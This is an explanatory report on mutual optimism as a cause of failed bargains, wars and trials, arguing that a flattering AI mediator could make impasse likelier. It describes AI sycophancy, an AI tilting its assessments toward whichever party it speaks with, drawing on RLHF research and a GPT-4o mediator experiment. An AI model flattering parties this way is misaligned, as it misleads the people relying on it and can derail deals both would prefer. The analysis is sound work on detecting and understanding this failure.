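# Mutual optimism as a cause of failed bargains and war, and how a flattering AI mediator could make it worse

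## What is mutual optimism, and what could a flattering mediator add to it?

Mutual optimism is one explanation of why bargaining fails and why some disputes end in war. Two rivals each estimate their chances of winning without a deal, and the estimates are too high to both be true, so each side holds out for more than the other will give. Political scientists use the idea mostly to explain wars. Economists use a similar idea to explain lawsuits, in which a plaintiff and a defendant who both expect to win pay for a trial they could have avoided by settling.

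Suppose two states with about equally strong armies claim the same river valley and agree to let one AI system mediate. The system meets privately with each government. It goes over the balance of forces with the first, dwells on whatever favours that government, and tells that government its position is strong and its rival will yield under pressure. It then tells the rival government the same thing about its own position. When the delegations meet, each expects to keep most of the valley and waits for the other to give in.

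That case is invented, but parts of it already exist. 24 Канал's *Перемовник Путіна Дмитрієв заявив, що радиться із ШІ щодо мирної угоди* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Kirill Dmitriev, Vladimir Putin's special envoy, told a conference in Moscow that he uses AI to help analyse drafts of a peace agreement with Ukraine. He said one can ask such a system how to make the agreement reflect the Russian position more fully, but he did not name the models. This is one government privately consulting an AI adviser for better arguments in an ongoing negotiation, not two governments asking the same mediator who would win.

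### Why a deal should exist

The theory starts from a puzzle that Fearon (1995) set out in its modern form in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. War kills soldiers and uses up money, and both sides know this before they start. Whatever border the fighting produces, the two governments could have agreed to it beforehand and kept the soldiers and the money. This is true even if each side thought the war was worth fighting, because both would have been better off getting the same terms without it. The puzzle is why they fail to find those terms.

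In Fearon's illustration, two players can split $100 in any way they both accept, or they can fight. Fighting costs each player $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole $100, so it is worth $30 to each of them (half of $100, minus $20). Neither should accept less than $30, and both should prefer any split that gives each of them more than that to fighting.

The $30 in that example is each player's reservation point, the worst deal a party would accept, which equals what it expects to get without a deal, net of costs. The splits between $30 and $70 form the bargaining range, the set of deals that both parties prefer to no deal. The costs of conflict are what the two sides together lose by fighting, as a share of what is in dispute. Here they are $40 out of $100, or 40 percent. The bargaining range is also $40 wide. As long as the two sides agree on the odds, can divide the stake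 and neither likes gambling, the range is at least as wide as the amount fighting would destroy.

Oddly, this means that a war with small losses can be harder to avoid by bargaining than a ruinous one, because a smaller mistake is enough to rule out a deal. Fearon measures losses against the value of winning, so even a bloody war may count as one with small losses if both sides value the prize enormously.

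A party's reservation point depends on its beliefs. Slantchev and Tarar (2011) explain in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* that a state can always fight, so it will demand at least as much in negotiations as it expects to gain by fighting. That expectation depends on the chance of victory, the likely length and cost of the war, and the behaviour of allies. An adviser who is too optimistic about any of these raises the state's minimum demand.

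Fearon found three reasons rational leaders might still fail to reach a deal. The first is private information. Each side knows things about its own forces and resolve that the other does not, and each has a reason to bluff, so neither can simply take the other's word. The second is commitment problems, in which a side would later have an incentive to break the agreement. The third is indivisible stakes, such as a throne that only one prince can occupy, though Fearon doubts that many disputes are of this kind. A mediator's assessments of who is strong do not affect the last two problems, because they can't make a promise binding or divide a throne.

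### Estimates that add up to more than one

The historian Geoffrey Blainey gave the best-known statement of mutual optimism in *The Causes of War* (1973): "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength" (quoted in Fearon). Blainey observed that most nations went to war with more optimism than the facts justified, and that the leaders on both sides expected to win. He called it "obviously impossible" for both to be right (quoted in The Sydney Institute's *The Paradoxes of War*).

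Suppose each player in the $100 example is certain of winning the fight. Each then values the fight at $80, which is the full $100 minus the $20 cost of fighting, and no split of $100 gives both players $80. The true odds and the costs haven't changed, so there are still deals that are better for both than fighting, but neither player can see them.

Wittman (1979), in *How a War Ends*, gave a less dramatic version when he asked why wars continue. He argued that they go on until both sides believe a settlement would leave them better off. The two states' estimates of their own chances of winning need not add up to one, because the states draw on different sources of information, and neither has to be certain of winning. The optimism gap is the amount by which the two estimates together exceed one. If one government puts its chances at 70 percent and the other puts its own at 60 percent, the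 gap is 0.3. Under the assumptions of Fearon's example, the bargaining range is empty once the gap exceeds the costs of conflict.

*Mutual Optimism and War* (Fey and Ramsay, 2007) also points out in passing that the two sides don't both have to think they are the likelier winner. If their estimates of their own chances add up to more than one, at least one estimate must be above a half, but the other can be well below it. Suppose a weak state has a true chance of 20 percent and believes it has 40, while its strong neighbour correctly believes it has 80. The estimates add up to 1.2, and the gap of 0.2 comes entirely from the weak state, even though it knows it is the underdog. By Fearon's account, the Japanese chief of staff gave his side an even chance on the eve of the war of 1904, while Russian leaders were almost sure of victory. A mediator can therefore do harm by telling the weaker party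 that its position is less bad than it is, without persuading anyone that they will win.

The mediator in the river valley also encouraged each government to believe that the other side would yield. Fearon showed that two states can agree completely about their relative strength and still fight if one of them misjudges how much the other is willing to suffer over the issue. In his model, one state chooses how much territory to grab, and the other then either acquiesces or goes to war. A bigger grab gains more if it succeeds but carries a greater risk of war. A government that believes its rival will back down has a strong reason to grab more, and it may overreach even when the bargaining range is wide. Blainey's claim, taken as a rule about all wars, is therefore too strong. "You are strong" and "they will yield" are separate errors, and the second can cause an impasse, the end of a negotiation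 without agreement, on its own.

Inflated estimates can arise without an AI system. Fearon lists three sources: emotional commitment, such as believing the nationalist story that one's own soldiers are braver; the complexity of war, which can lead analysts with the same facts to different forecasts; and private information. Blainey leaned towards emotional explanations and also blamed leaders' habit of surrounding themselves with yes-men. Only private information fits a strict definition of rationality. Even in that case, Fey and Ramsay argue that rational rivals would realise their optimism was mistaken, though Slantchev and Tarar dispute this.

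A flattering mediator is most like a yes-man, except that a yes-man advises only one government. A single mediator advises both, so it could cause two governments to disagree about the odds when they had agreed before consulting it.

### What a mediator does in private

Private sessions are an ordinary part of mediation. CLIC's *Private meetings with the mediator*, a guide for people in legal disputes in Hong Kong, explains that parties often hide their real priorities and possible concessions from the other side for fear of looking weak. They can speak more freely alone with the mediator, who needs permission to pass on what they disclose. The mediator goes through the strengths and weaknesses of the party's case and asks what would happen if the dispute went on. This practice, called reality testing, makes a party face the weaknesses of its position. CLIC describes it as a way to find out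 whether a party's assumptions are realistic and whether an offer is better than risking a trial.

The mediator directly influences the party's reservation point. Confidentiality makes the party candid, but it also makes it hard for either party to compare what it heard with what the mediator told the other. This is harmless as long as the two accounts agree.

Diplomats do much the same. UNITAR's *A Manual for UN Mediators* (2010) describes shuttle diplomacy, in which the mediator travels between the parties, and proximity talks, in which the parties sit in the same building and the mediator walks between their rooms. One mediator said that 80 percent of the work in the Guatemalan peace process was separate discussions with each party. A mediator who meets the parties separately may be tempted to please each one, and envoys whose advice appears in the manual warn against this. One says to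 tell "the same truth" to all. Another calls it a cardinal rule to describe the situation as it is, "not as they would like to hear it," and warns against assuring a party that the mediator is on its side.

AI systems now hold sessions of this type, at least in experiments. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, Bergen and Kraus (2026) describe a system they built on OpenAI's GPT-4o that prepares a person for a negotiation by questioning them alone. It is given no information about the other parties' preferences, partly so that copies can prepare every party to a dispute at the same time. Bergen and Kraus had 38 students prepare for a dispute among roommates over chores, guests and quiet hours. Twenty talked with the AI system for eight to ten minutes, and 18 talked with a professional human mediator. The AI system affirmed the student in 36.6 percent of its messages, compared with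 18.9 percent for the human mediators. Afterwards, the students in the AI group rated the disputed issues slightly more important than before (up 0.20 on a five-point scale), while those in the human mediator group rated them less important (down 0.36). Bergen and Kraus read this as a sign of entrenchment.

The samples are small, no actual negotiation followed, and agreeing that someone's dislike of vacuuming is reasonable is very different from telling a government that it would win a war. The habit was also easy to reduce. Bergen and Kraus instructed the system to validate less and added a phase of reality testing, and with 22 new students, affirmation fell to 16.8 percent of messages. However, the students' trust in the mediator no longer rose by a statistically significant amount, so a more candid mediator may gain less trust.

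People who worry about AI mediators usually worry about bias. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026), for example, warns that biases learned from human text would keep a mediator from being neutral. Flattery is harder to catch than bias, because a mediator that flatters both parties equally favours neither, and a test for favouritism would not detect it.

### Why AI systems flatter

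In this report, an adviser flatters someone when it tilts its assessment towards what that person would like to hear. Researchers call this sycophancy. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) define it as a tendency to affirm a user's stance even when this conflicts with the facts or sound judgment. They trace much of it to how developers train language models on human approval.

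In outline, that training (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF) starts with people comparing pairs of answers and marking the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to predict which answers people will like. Developers then adjust the language model to produce answers with high predicted scores. If the people comparing answers tend to prefer those that agree with the user over those that correct the user, the reward model learns that preference, and the last step amplifies it. Shapira and colleagues prove that under light training pressure, agreement with false beliefs increases if agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones.

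They also measured how often this happens. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and had public reward models score them. The agreeing replies scored higher on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. Where the correcting replies scored higher, selecting answers by score made the model less sycophantic. Human approval therefore doesn't always reward flattery, but it does so often enough to matter. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts how OpenAI withdrew an excessively flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025.

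For a mediator, the direction of the bias matters more than its frequency. Shapira and colleagues stress that the bias favours the stance of whoever is asking, not one side of a debate, and can reward agreement with opposite stances on the same topic. If the claimants to the river valley consulted such a system one after the other, it would favour each in turn.

Shapira and colleagues also show mathematically that the amplification nearly vanishes when the model, before this training, already answers a question the same way almost regardless of what the user thinks. It can be largest when the model could go either way. They tested trivia and similar questions with known answers, so applying this to forecasts of war is an extrapolation, but who would win a fight over a river valley looks like a question on which a model could go either way.

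The claim that a flattering mediator can make a bargain fail depends on each of several steps. The mediator tilts its assessment towards whichever party it is talking to. Each party believes what it hears and raises its reservation point. The two tilts add up instead of cancelling out, until the optimism gap exceeds the costs of conflict. The parties then fail to reach a deal that both would have preferred to fighting.

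## Do two inflated assessments cancel out or add up?

A mediator that flatters both claimants to the river valley overstates each government's chances when it meets that government in private. The two errors run in opposite directions, so an average of the two assessments would show no bias. But the errors add up when the governments try to reach a deal, as a little algebra shows.

### The condition for a deal

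The two governments are A and B, and the whole valley has a value of 1. A's true chance of winning a war is p, so B's is 1 − p. War would cost A cA and B cB, as shares of the valley's value. The mediator inflates A's estimate of its own chances by eA and B's by eB. In this example, both governments take the mediator at its word, neither likes or dislikes gambling, and the winner of a war takes the whole valley.

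A now expects p + eA − cA from a war and will accept no less in a deal. B expects 1 − p + eB − cB and insists on keeping at least that share. The most B will concede to A is what remains, p − eB + cB. A deal exists only if A's minimum is no higher than B's maximum:

p + eA − cA ≤ p − eB + cB

A's true chance appears on both sides and drops out, which leaves:

eA + eB ≤ cA + cB

The left side is the optimism gap, and the right side is the costs of conflict. The width of the bargaining range equals the costs minus the gap. Since p has dropped out, the same flattery narrows the range equally for two well-matched states and for a strong state facing a weak one. How the mediator divides the flattery doesn't matter either. Inflating one side's estimate by 0.2 narrows the range as much as inflating both by 0.1.

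Suppose p is 0.5 and war would cost each side 0.1. With honest assessments, A wants at least 0.40 of the valley and B will concede up to 0.60, so the range of possible deals is 0.20 wide. If the mediator inflates each side's estimate by 0.08, A wants at least 0.48, B will concede up to 0.52, and the range shrinks to 0.04. If it inflates each estimate by 0.12, A wants at least 0.52 and B will concede only 0.48, so no deal is possible.

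A mediator could instead make an error of the same size but tell both governments that A's chance is 0.62. A again wants at least 0.52, but B is now more pessimistic about its own prospects and will concede up to 0.72. The range has moved in A's favour but is still 0.20 wide, because the errors, eA = 0.12 and eB = −0.12, sum to zero.

| A's chance of winning, as told to A | A's chance of winning, as told to B | Least A accepts | Most B concedes | Width of range |
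| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.04 |
| 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.48 | empty |
| 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.20 |

So errors cancel when they favour the same side in both rooms, and they add up when they favour whichever side is listening. The consistent error doesn't cause a war, though it may lead B to give up 12 percent of the valley that it could have kept.

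The average of 0.62 and 0.38 is 0.50, the true value, so an auditor who looked only at average error would approve the mediator that ruins the deal and reject the one that preserves it. The relevant measure is the difference between what the mediator tells A and what it tells B about A's chances, and calculating it requires access to both private sessions.

The algebra uses the beliefs the governments end up with, which may differ from what the mediator told them. If each government moved only halfway towards the mediator's figure, the mediator would have to inflate its figures by twice as much to have the same effect. Flattery about the costs of war also narrows the bargaining range. Each point taken off a government's estimate of its own costs narrows the range as much as a point added to its estimated odds of winning.

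### Small tilts raise the risk of impasse

In the example, the governments' own estimates are perfect until the mediator tilts them. Real estimates contain errors, and in some disputes these make both sides hopeful. Suppose that without flattery the optimism gap follows a bell curve across disputes, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and that the costs of conflict are still 0.2. A deal is then impossible only when the gap exceeds 0.2, which is two standard deviations above average and happens in about 2 percent of disputes.

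A mediator that inflates each side's estimate by 0.05 raises the average gap to 0.1. A gap one standard deviation above average is now enough to rule out a deal, so about 16 percent of disputes end in impasse. If the mediator inflates each estimate by 0.10, half of disputes do.

In the simple arithmetic, inflating each side's assessment by 0.05 looked safe because it used up only half of the range. When chance is included, the same inflation makes impasse about seven times as likely. The harm grows faster than the flattery, with the first 0.05 adding about 14 percentage points to the risk and the next 0.05 adding about 34. Someone who tested the milder mediator on a handful of disputes could easily miss the problem, since five out of six would still end in a deal. A mediator that told both sides the same wrong number would leave the risk at 2 percent.

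The percentages depend on the spread of 0.1, which is made up. They depend at least as much on the costs of fighting. In Fearon's example, where fighting destroys 40 percent of the prize, the risk of impasse would be only about 2 percent if each side inflated its assessment by 0.10.

### The same condition in lawsuits

Economists who study the courts found the same condition for trials. *An Economic Analysis of the Courts* (Landes, 1974) gives an early version for criminal cases. A prosecutor and a defendant each estimate the chance of a conviction. If they agree, and the defendant doesn't enjoy gambling, both do better with a guilty plea and a reduced sentence, because a trial would cost each of them more. A trial becomes more likely when the prosecutor's estimate is higher than the defendant's, because each side then rates its own chances higher than the other side does.

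Landes also showed that such a disagreement is generally more likely to end in a trial when the possible sentence is heavier. The river valley's rule about costs applies here too, because a heavier sentence makes the same difference of opinion matter more, while the saving from avoiding a trial may stay much the same. Only 13 percent of defendants in US district courts went to trial in 1967. The model predicts a low figure if most prosecutors and defendants roughly agree about the odds, trials are costly and most defendants dislike risk.

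*Suit and Settlement vs. Trial* (Shavell, 1981) gives a numerical example for civil suits. A plaintiff who wins will get $10,000. A trial costs the plaintiff $1,000 and the defendant $1,500, and the defendant thinks the plaintiff has a 50 percent chance of winning. If the plaintiff agrees, the plaintiff will take anything above $4,000 and the defendant will pay anything below $6,500. If the plaintiff's estimate rises to 60 percent, the range shrinks to between $5,000 and $6,500. At 80 percent, the plaintiff wants at least $7,000, the defendant still won't pay more than $6,500, and they go to trial. The joint trial costs are a quarter of the stake, so the two sides can't settle once the plaintiff's estimate is more than 25 percentage points above the defendant's, which here means above 75 percent.

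Those figures assume that each side pays its own lawyers. Shavell found that when the parties agree on the size of the judgment, optimism is more likely to prevent a settlement if the loser pays both sides' costs, as in Britain. A plaintiff and a defendant who both expect to win each expect the other to pay, so the cost of a trial worries them less. With these numbers, the optimism gap that rules out a settlement falls from 0.25 to 0.20. A government that plans to make its defeated enemy pay for a war has the same reason to worry less about the cost.

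Yildiz (2010), in *Bargaining with Optimism*, a survey of this research, puts the condition in one line. There is no possible settlement when

p1 − p2 > (c1 + c2) / J

Here p1 and p2 are the plaintiff's and the defendant's estimates of the chance that the plaintiff wins, c1 and c2 are their legal costs, and J is the judgment. The defendant puts its own chance of winning at 1 − p2, so p1 − p2 equals the optimism gap. Yildiz traces the model to Landes, Richard Posner, Shavell, and Henry Farber and Harry Katz.

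In this model, going to court is the best plan for each party given what it believes. Neither has overlooked a deal it would have liked, so neither has a reason to think the talks went wrong. The same would be true of two governments if a mediator's flattery had made them too optimistic to agree.

Risk aversion makes the condition less strict. A risk-averse party will accept a worse settlement to avoid an uncertain trial, which widens the range of settlements both sides would accept and leaves more room for optimism. This presumably helps less when a mediator makes victory look nearly certain, because the trial then seems less risky.

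Litigants can also compromise without settling. Yildiz describes research by Prescott, Spier and Yoon on "high-low" contracts, in which the two sides go to trial but agree beforehand on a high payment if the plaintiff wins and a low one if the plaintiff loses. Optimistic litigants who dislike risk can find this attractive because each can bet on winning while limiting the loss, though they still pay for the trial.

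### When the winner takes everything

The damage also depends on how finely the court or the war can divide the prize. In *The Role of Judicial Discretion in Dispute Settlement*, Andreoni and Madoff (2007) started from the puzzle of why disputed wills are settled out of court less often than other civil suits. By the figures they cite, courts resolve 40 percent of disputed wills but fewer than 8 percent of other civil suits, though the figure for wills comes from a single county's records. American judges can only uphold or reject a will or a gift, while in many other suits they can choose an amount in between.

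In the model, the judge rates the strength of the plaintiff's claim from 0 to 1. Under a winner-take-all rule, the plaintiff gets everything if the strength is above one half and nothing otherwise. Under judicial discretion, the plaintiff gets a share equal to the strength. In the worked example, an unbiased observer would consider every strength equally likely, but each litigant believes there is a 60 percent chance that the judge will favor its side. Under winner-take-all, each expects 60 percent of the money, so the optimism gap is 0.2 and a settlement requires joint costs of at least 20 percent of the stake. Under discretion, each expects only 55 percent, because a litigant who is confident of having the better case still can't be sure how generous the judge will be. Joint costs of 10 percent are then enough for a settlement.

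The river valley example is the bad case because the winner takes the whole valley. If the outcome were graded, as in Andreoni and Madoff's example, each government's inflation of 0.12 would count for only 0.06, and a bargaining range of 0.08 would remain. Some wars are more like this, with a modest military advantage moving the border by a few miles.

Andreoni and Madoff also tested the idea on 80 students in Wisconsin, who played a brother and sister fighting over $400,000 of their mother's money. Each pair had 15 minutes to settle in an online chat before the case went to court, which would cost each of them $10,000. Half of the pairs read that the judge would give one sibling the whole amount, and the other half that the judge would divide it fairly. The two groups were about equally overconfident. On average, the brothers thought the brother's fair share was $318,000, while the sisters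 thought it was about $112,000. Half of the pairs who were told to expect a fair division settled, compared with a quarter of those who were told that one sibling would get everything.

That is a difference of only five pairs (10 out of 20 against 5 out of 20), and the effect in the simplest regression is 25 percentage points with a standard error of 15. The effect is larger and clearer in regressions that control for how far apart each pair's views were. The experiment supports the theory but is not strong evidence on its own.

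One form of arbitration seems to contradict it. In final-offer arbitration, the arbitrator has to choose one of the two parties' offers, yet parties settle more often under this rule than when the arbitrator is free to choose any amount. Yildiz reports that Farber and Max Bazerman took this as evidence that optimism alone can't explain why people fail to settle. Andreoni and Madoff answer that the parties in final-offer arbitration write the two possible outcomes themselves. Each has a reason to make a moderate offer so that the arbitrator will pick it, and this brings the offers closer together. In a war or a court ruling on a will, the two sides don't set the possible outcomes this way.

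### "Wait and they will yield"

The algebra so far leaves out the mediator's other message, a prediction that the rival will yield in the talks. The effect of this prediction is harder to work out. In Fearon's model the rival can only acquiesce or fight, but in most negotiations it can also refuse and keep talking.

Yildiz modeled this situation as two players dividing a dollar. At each date, chance determines which player makes an offer, and the other accepts or refuses. After a refusal, they move to the next date, when the dollar is worth less. If they never agree, both get nothing. A player's chance of making the offer represents bargaining power, because whoever makes the offer can keep everything except what the other needs to accept. The players are optimistic when their estimates of their own chances of making a future offer add up to more than one. Each knows the other's estimate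 and thinks it is wrong. The model therefore drops the common prior, the assumption that two parties would hold the same beliefs if they had the same information.

An example in Ali (2006) shows that optimism causes delay when there are only two dates. Whoever makes the offer at the last date can take the whole dollar. If both players are certain they will make that offer, neither will accept half today, so they wait.

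Suppose that the dollar loses a tenth of its value between dates and that each player is certain of making every future offer, the most optimistic belief possible. With seven dates, each expects to get the whole dollar on the last date, which is worth 53 cents today. No split gives both players 53 cents, so they wait until the last date and lose 47 percent of the value.

With eight dates, the dollar at the end is worth only 48 cents today. The two players' claims of 48 cents each total 96 cents, which is less than a dollar, so they settle at once. Whoever makes the offer keeps 52 cents and gives the other player 48.

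With a ninth date, both players know that if they don't settle today, they will settle tomorrow on the terms just described. Each is still certain of making tomorrow's offer, but it would bring only 52 cents because the other player would refuse anything below 48. Getting 52 cents tomorrow is worth 47 cents today, so again they settle at once. The same reasoning applies to any number of additional dates.

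The players remain as optimistic about their power as before, but that power is worth less. When both expect to do well by holding out, each must be offered a large share before accepting, which leaves little for the stronger player to win. Yildiz proves more generally, in *Bargaining Without a Common Prior*, that players who will stay sufficiently optimistic for long enough agree immediately. Ali found that steady optimism can bring delays back when there are three or more parties, but Yildiz notes that the loss from these delays shrinks towards zero as offers become more frequent.

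This doesn't protect the governments from the effects of exaggerated claims about their armies. In Yildiz's model, a player gets nothing without an agreement, so the other side's stubbornness limits what a player can gain from optimism. But a government can start a war without the other side's consent, just as a plaintiff can insist on a trial. If A believes that fighting would get it 0.52 of the valley after costs, B's high expectations don't lower that figure.

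The result also may not apply to private sessions. The players settle quickly partly because each knows exactly how optimistic the other is, and two governments that a mediator has flattered separately wouldn't know this. Yildiz's *Waiting to Persuade* suggests that when beliefs are private, players will try to look more confident than they are and to find out whether the other side is bluffing, and that this would add to the delay.

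### Deadlines

The two-date example depended on a deadline after which no deal is possible, and real negotiations often have one. *Durability, Deadline, and Election Effects in Bargaining* (Simsek and Yildiz, 2014) gives a less extreme example. Ann and Bob each expect to have three-quarters of the bargaining power at the deadline. If they miss it, they both get nothing, so the whole dollar is at stake at that point and each expects to get 75 cents. Suppose that a dollar at the deadline is worth more than two-thirds of a dollar today. Each then expects waiting to be worth more than 50 cents today (two-thirds of three-quarters is a half), so no split today can satisfy both, and they wait until the last minute.

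As in the algebra for the valley, the comparison is between an optimism gap and a cost, here the cost of waiting. It also limits the loss. Once waiting would destroy more than half of the dollar's value, even a player who expected to take all of it at the deadline, the most anyone can expect, would prefer an even split now. The waste can therefore approach one half but can't exceed it.

Both players know from the start that they will wait, and the delay can be wasteful even given their own beliefs. For example, they could agree that whoever is picked to make the offer at the second date gets the whole dollar. Each would be as hopeful about that as about the deadline, and they would lose far less time. In the lawsuit model, by contrast, going to court was the best plan the parties could find given their beliefs.

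Simsek and Yildiz point out that the delay in earlier models vanished if the exact date of the deadline was uncertain, because those models let bargaining power change abruptly from moment to moment. If power is durable, so that whoever is strong today will probably still be strong next week, the delay survives. Durable power also means that delay doesn't require a deadline. Any event that will settle the balance of power for a long time can cause it, provided each side expects the event to go its way.

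Elections are the main example. House Republicans were reluctant to negotiate over tax cuts in late 1999 because they hoped to win back the presidency. They won it and passed a large tax cut in 2001. Between 1947 and 1990, Congress enacted 25 percent fewer important laws in the two years before a presidential election than in the two years after, by a count that Simsek and Yildiz take from David Mayhew. The difference fits the theory, though legislators may have other reasons to avoid big decisions before an election.

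A mediator's advice to hold out is therefore more dangerous when it gives governments a date to wait for. Telling both governments that they will have the upper hand from now on should cause little delay under Yildiz's assumptions, but telling each that the spring campaign or the coming election abroad will favor it gives both a reason to stop negotiating until then.

### Waiting to persuade

Optimists will also wait if they expect the other side to change its mind. In *Waiting to Persuade*, Yildiz lets the players revise their estimates as they watch who gets to make the offers. A player who believes she is in the stronger position must also believe that events will probably show it. She expects her opponent to be persuaded by the evidence and accept her terms. Her opponent expects the same of her, so both wait.

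People learn most from the first pieces of evidence, so waiting looks most promising at the start. The players settle once the other side is learning too slowly to be worth waiting for, and by then they may still disagree a good deal. Suppose their estimates add up to 1.5 at first, their opinions are about as firm as if they had already watched ten rounds, and each round of delay costs 1 percent of the value. By Yildiz's equations, they settle in the tenth round, after delay has used up about 9 percent of the value. The optimism gap has fallen only from 0.5 to 0.26 by then, and it would take nearly 500 rounds to become too small to cause any delay.

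In other cases the wait destroys more of the value, about 17 percent in one of Yildiz's calculations, though a deadline can destroy nearly half. If the players' opinions are very firm, they settle at once, however far apart they are, because neither hopes to persuade the other. So an adviser who says "you are right and they will never see it" delays a deal less than one who says "you are right and they will soon see it," as the mediator in the valley told both governments.

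Yildiz also discusses mediated talks, where the model closely resembles the river valley case. When a mediator makes proposals, as the United States did between Israel and the Palestinians in December 2000, each proposal may favour one side, and that side is in effect making the offer. The parties may disagree about how close the mediator is to each of them, and they learn more about this from each new proposal. A flattering mediator would give both parties the impression that it is on their side. Each would then have a reason to reject today's terms and wait for the mediator's next proposal, expecting it to be favourable and to persuade the other side.

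*Pretrial Negotiations Under Optimism* (Vasserman and Yildiz, 2018) combines the two kinds of optimism. The plaintiff and defendant disagree about how a judge will rule, and decisive evidence, such as an internal memo, may reveal the answer at any time before the trial. Each side thinks the evidence will probably favour it. They put off settling as long as their disagreement about what the evidence would bring is worth more than the cost of waiting.

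Suppose that proof of the defendant's liability would lead to a $100,000 settlement, that decisive evidence has a 5 percent chance of appearing each week, and that the two sides together spend $1,000 a week on the case. If each side puts its chances at 68 percent, the optimism gap is 0.36, and their expectations for the coming week differ by $1,800 (5 percent of 0.36 times $100,000). That is more than the week costs them, so they wait. With a gap of 0.1, the difference is only $500, and another week isn't worth the money.

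In this model, if no evidence turns up, the outcome depends on the size of the optimism gap. When the plaintiff has the stronger bargaining position, slightly optimistic parties settle some time before the trial, moderately optimistic ones settle on the courthouse steps, and very optimistic ones let the judge decide. On the courthouse steps, the parties have only the ruling left to wait for, so settlement once again depends on how the optimism gap compares with the cost of a trial as a share of the judgment. Vasserman and Yildiz cite Arizona figures showing that 70 percent of civil cases settled within 30 days of the trial date and 13 percent on the day itself. The model predicts such late settlements, but so do some models in which the parties have private information and no excess optimism.

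## Would rational rivals see through their own optimism?

In Yildiz's models of waiting, each player knows that the other is just as confident, yet doesn't become less confident as a result. This is odd, because a well-informed rival's willingness to fight is evidence of its strength, and a rational leader should take that evidence into account. Fey and Ramsay argued in 2007 that if leaders reason this way, mutual optimism can't cause a war.

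### The dice game

Fey and Ramsay begin with a game in which Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own roll. They then announce at the same time whether they want to play. If both do, the player with the higher number wins 1 and the other loses 1, or neither wins anything if they tie. Each also pays a small fee, less than one-sixth, for playing. If either declines, nothing happens.

Suppose Alice rolls a 4 and thinks only about her own die. She would beat three of Bob's six possible numbers and lose to two, so playing is worth one-sixth on average, which is more than the fee. She wants to play with a 4, 5 or 6 and declines with anything lower. Bob reasons the same way.

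But Alice's answer only matters if Bob says yes, and Bob says no with a 3 or less. If he says yes, her 4 can at best tie, so she should decline. Bob should decline with a 4 for the same reason. That leaves only 5s and 6s, and a 5 can only tie or lose against those, so both should decline with a 5 too. Two players with 6s would tie and pay the fee for nothing, so neither player ever agrees to play.

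If both players roll a 5 and each considers only their own die, each would put their chance of winning at two-thirds. The two estimates add up to more than one, as they do when two governments are overconfident. A high roll stands for a good report on the quality of one's troops or the loyalty of one's allies. A government with such a report should infer that a rival who is ready to fight has probably had a good report too.

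Serena (2019), in *A Game-Free Microfoundation of Mutual Optimism*, uses the term "informational naivety" for failing to draw any such inference from a rival's actions. He likens it to the winner's curse in auctions. A bidder tends to win when the others have had worse news about the object, so a bidder who doesn't allow for this bids too much.

### The theorem

The dice game illustrates a general theorem. Fey and Ramsay imagine a list of every situation the two countries might be in, covering their armies, allies and anything else that affects a war. They assume that:

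- the two sides have a common prior, so any difference in their beliefs comes from what each has learned;
- both draw every conclusion that their information allows;
- war is a public event, so both sides know when it is about to happen;
- either side can choose a negotiated settlement, even if the other stands firm;
- the terms of that settlement may depend on the true situation, but not on which side asked for it.

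Under these assumptions no equilibrium includes a war. (An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither side could do better by changing its own.)

The proof is short. Suppose there were an equilibrium with wars in it, and collect all the situations in which war breaks out. In each of them both sides must expect at least as much from fighting as from settling, since otherwise one of them would have settled. Both also know that they are somewhere in this collection, because war is public. So the comparison must hold on average across the whole collection. If p is a side's average chance of winning, r its average share in a settlement and c its average cost of fighting, then

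pA ≥ rA + cA and pB ≥ rB + cB

The two chances of winning add up to one, and so do the two shares. Adding the inequalities gives

1 ≥ 1 + cA + cB

which is impossible if war costs anything. The two estimates can add up to more than one in a particular situation, as they do when Alice and Bob both roll a 5. They can't do so on average across all the situations in which both sides would fight.

Economists had already proved similar results about trade. If two rational people share a prior, it can't be common knowledge that both expect to gain from the same bet. Fey and Ramsay extended this to a choice in which the value of the peaceful alternative is also uncertain. In their example, if two countries with a hot line both know that they are about to fight, at least one will want to call with an offer that the other will accept.

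### Leaders who ignore bad news

Real leaders don't draw every conclusion that their information allows. For example, a leader might receive reports when the army is strong but none when it is weak. A perfectly rational leader would infer weakness from the silence, but a busy or wishful one might not. Fey and Ramsay prove that their result still holds when leaders make this kind of mistake, provided two conditions are met.

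Leaders must be "nondeluded", which means that they never rule out the true situation. Their beliefs must also be "nested", which means that if two sets of possibilities a leader might have in mind on different occasions overlap, one lies inside the other. The leader who hears only about strength meets both conditions. When the army is strong, this leader knows it, and when it is weak, the leader thinks it could be either. If such a leader would fight in both cases, the vague belief must be enough to justify fighting, and that belief is accurate on average, so the proof works as before.

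If either condition fails, optimism can lead to war again. A deluded leader who has ruled out defeat may gladly fight a war they are certain to lose.

The need for nesting is less obvious. Suppose a government would win a war unless the enemy has a strong fleet or a secret ally. Of seven equally likely situations, three have neither danger, two have the fleet and two have the ally. The government always notices when a danger is absent but never when one is present. When the enemy has the fleet, the government learns only that there is no ally. It still considers five situations possible and would win in three of them, so it puts its chances at 60 percent. It makes the same estimate when the enemy has the ally. When there is no danger, it correctly expects to win.

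This government never rates its chances below 60 percent, yet it would win only three times in seven, or 43 percent of the time. A rival that can't tell the seven situations apart correctly gives itself 57 percent. The two estimates always add up to at least 1.17, so if the costs of conflict are below 0.17, the two sides may fight. (The probabilities come from an example in Fey and Ramsay's appendix, while the fleet and the ally are only there to make it concrete.)

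An adviser could produce this pattern without lying, by reporting every favourable fact and leaving out the rest. A careful government that heard there was no ally would ask why the adviser hadn't mentioned the fleet. A government that took the report at face value would be vulnerable to a war caused by optimism.

### Can one side impose peace?

Slantchev and Tarar accept the mathematics but reject the assumption that either side can always choose a settlement. A state that wants to avoid war has to offer the other side terms at least as good as fighting.

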